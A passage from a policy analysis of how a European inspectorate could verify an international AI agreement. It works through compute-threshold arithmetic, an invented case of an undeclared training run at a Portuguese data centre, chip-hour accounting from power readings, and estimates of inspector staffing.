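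The reply also gets weaker with time. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year, according to the research that MIRI's draft treaty relies on. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, after four years it would need:

10,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 123 chips

An inspectorate that could find every important site today might miss most of them by 2030, unless the agreement also slowed research. Counting chips is therefore a good basis for an agreement that starts soon but a poor basis for one that starts in ten years.

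### An undeclared training run

The following invented case tests the three designs. A company from outside the EU owns a data centre in Portugal. The assumptions are:

- An agreement requires companies to declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations before it starts.
- The data centre has 20,000 H100s, all on the register, and the company says that they only serve customers.
- In fact, it uses 10,000 of them to train a new model for 88 days, at 40% of their top speed.
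- On day 20, an engineer reports the run to the regional body.
- The company refuses to let inspectors in, a judge rules within three days, and the police open the door a day later.

At full speed, an H100 performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run therefore reaches the limit after:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

| Design | First steps | Inspectors inside | Operations by then |
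|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed team | Local members go to the site on day 20 | Day 24 | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Regional inspectors | They travel and arrive on day 21 | Day 25 | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Split | The regional office asks the Portuguese authority, which takes two weeks to agree and arrives on day 35 | Day 39 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The mixed team gains only a day over the regional inspectors. The split is too late because one authority has to persuade another. If the Portuguese authority agreed within two days, its inspectors would still be inside on day 27, just in time. But if the agreement gave it the same four months that the AI Office has to answer a national authority, the reply could come around day 140, long after the run had ended.

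As well as access for inspectors, an AI agreement would need temporary orders that stop a training run and remain in force during an appeal. Under the Euratom Treaty, a company's appeal suspends a sanction. If an AI agreement had the same rule, a company could keep training while the court considered its case.

The inspectors would also find nothing wrong if they only counted chips, because all 20,000 would be there. They would have to check what the chips had been doing. Baker and colleagues describe a method like nuclear accounting, in which inspectors estimate total computing from measurements such as power use and compare it with the declared work.

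Over 30 days, 20,000 chips can provide 14.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the power readings suggest that the chips worked for 13.5 million, but the company's customer records account for only 6.5 million. The unexplained 7 million chip-hours equal about 9,700 chips running day and night. If the readings had a standard error of 5%, or about 0.7 million chip-hours, measurement error could not explain the gap.

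A run on 1,000 chips would use only 0.7 million chip-hours a month and could easily go undetected within that error. But it would need about 290 days to reach the limit, giving inspectors and whistleblowers more time to notice it. The method is not ready for use because it has several unsolved technical problems, which Baker and colleagues list.

Foreign ownership adds difficulties. The engineers who control the run may be abroad and could copy the model out and delete the logs before the police arrived. The regional body would need help from the owner's home state, probably through the global inspectorate. Under MIRI's draft treaty, each state must prevent forbidden runs by anyone within its jurisdiction, so both Portugal and the home state might be responsible.

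The host government could also be a problem, since a Portuguese official might be tempted to warn the company if the data centre was a large investment. The lead of a mixed team should therefore be able to withhold a tip from the team's national members until the visit begins, even if that means losing the day their help would save.

Under the present AI Act, the regional body could do much less. The company might have to notify the Commission of the run, but AI Office officials could not enter the building to find out more.

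Without the engineer, even a good inspectorate might miss the run. If inspectors came every 91 days, an 88-day run could start after one visit and finish before the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as ready for use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Cameras, power meters and records that the owner cannot alter would have to cover the time between visits.

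### How many inspectors would it take?

Suppose the region has 50 sites, and three inspectors visit each one four times a year for two days:

50 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 person-days

That is about as much time as the IAEA spent in the states covered by the 1973 agreement after the partnership reforms. The number of sites is the least certain input. If a tenth of the world's data centres above 10 megawatts were in the EU, the 2023 estimate would imply between 34 and 133 sites there. That estimate includes data centres that do not specialise in AI, but companies have built many more since.

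| Change to the first estimate | Calculation | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 4 × 3 × 2 | 1,200 |
| Only the 20 largest sites | 20 × 4 × 3 × 2 | 480 |
| One visit a year, with sensors in between | 50 × 1 × 3 × 2 | 300 |
| Monthly visits | 50 × 12 × 3 × 2 | 3,600 |
| A lower threshold that covers 1,000 sites | 1,000 × 4 × 3 × 2 | 24,000 |
| Two inspectors at every site every day | 50 × 2 × 365 | 36,500 |

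The last row matters because MIRI's draft treaty would initially give inspectors continuous access to the chips. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days at more than 1,300 nuclear sites and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Keeping inspectors permanently at 50 European data centres would take more than twice as many days a year. Keeping them only at the ten largest sites and visiting the other 40 every quarter would take 8,260 person-days a year.

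The number of inspectors needed for 1,200 person-days a year depends on how many days each spends on site. If each spent 100 days a year at data centres, 12 would be enough. But inspectors also prepare visits, read files and write reports. At ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, about 335 inspectors spent 4,116 days on inspections in 2024, an average of only 12 days each. At that rate, 1,200 person-days would take about 100 people, more than the AI Office's two enforcement units had in summer 2026. French inspectors have many other duties, so the number needed is probably between 12 and 100.

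Technology could reduce the work. The Joint Research Centre (2026) has developed an AI tool for Euratom's surveillance cameras that cuts the number of events staff must review by 98%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit only the largest clusters and open a few racks at random to check the remote monitoring for tampering.

The total would also depend on how work was divided with a global inspectorate. If the inspectorate sent three people on every visit, the 1,200 person-days would double to 2,400, much as inspection work did in Europe's nuclear plants before 1992. If it sent one person on a quarter of the visits, it would add only 100 person-days.
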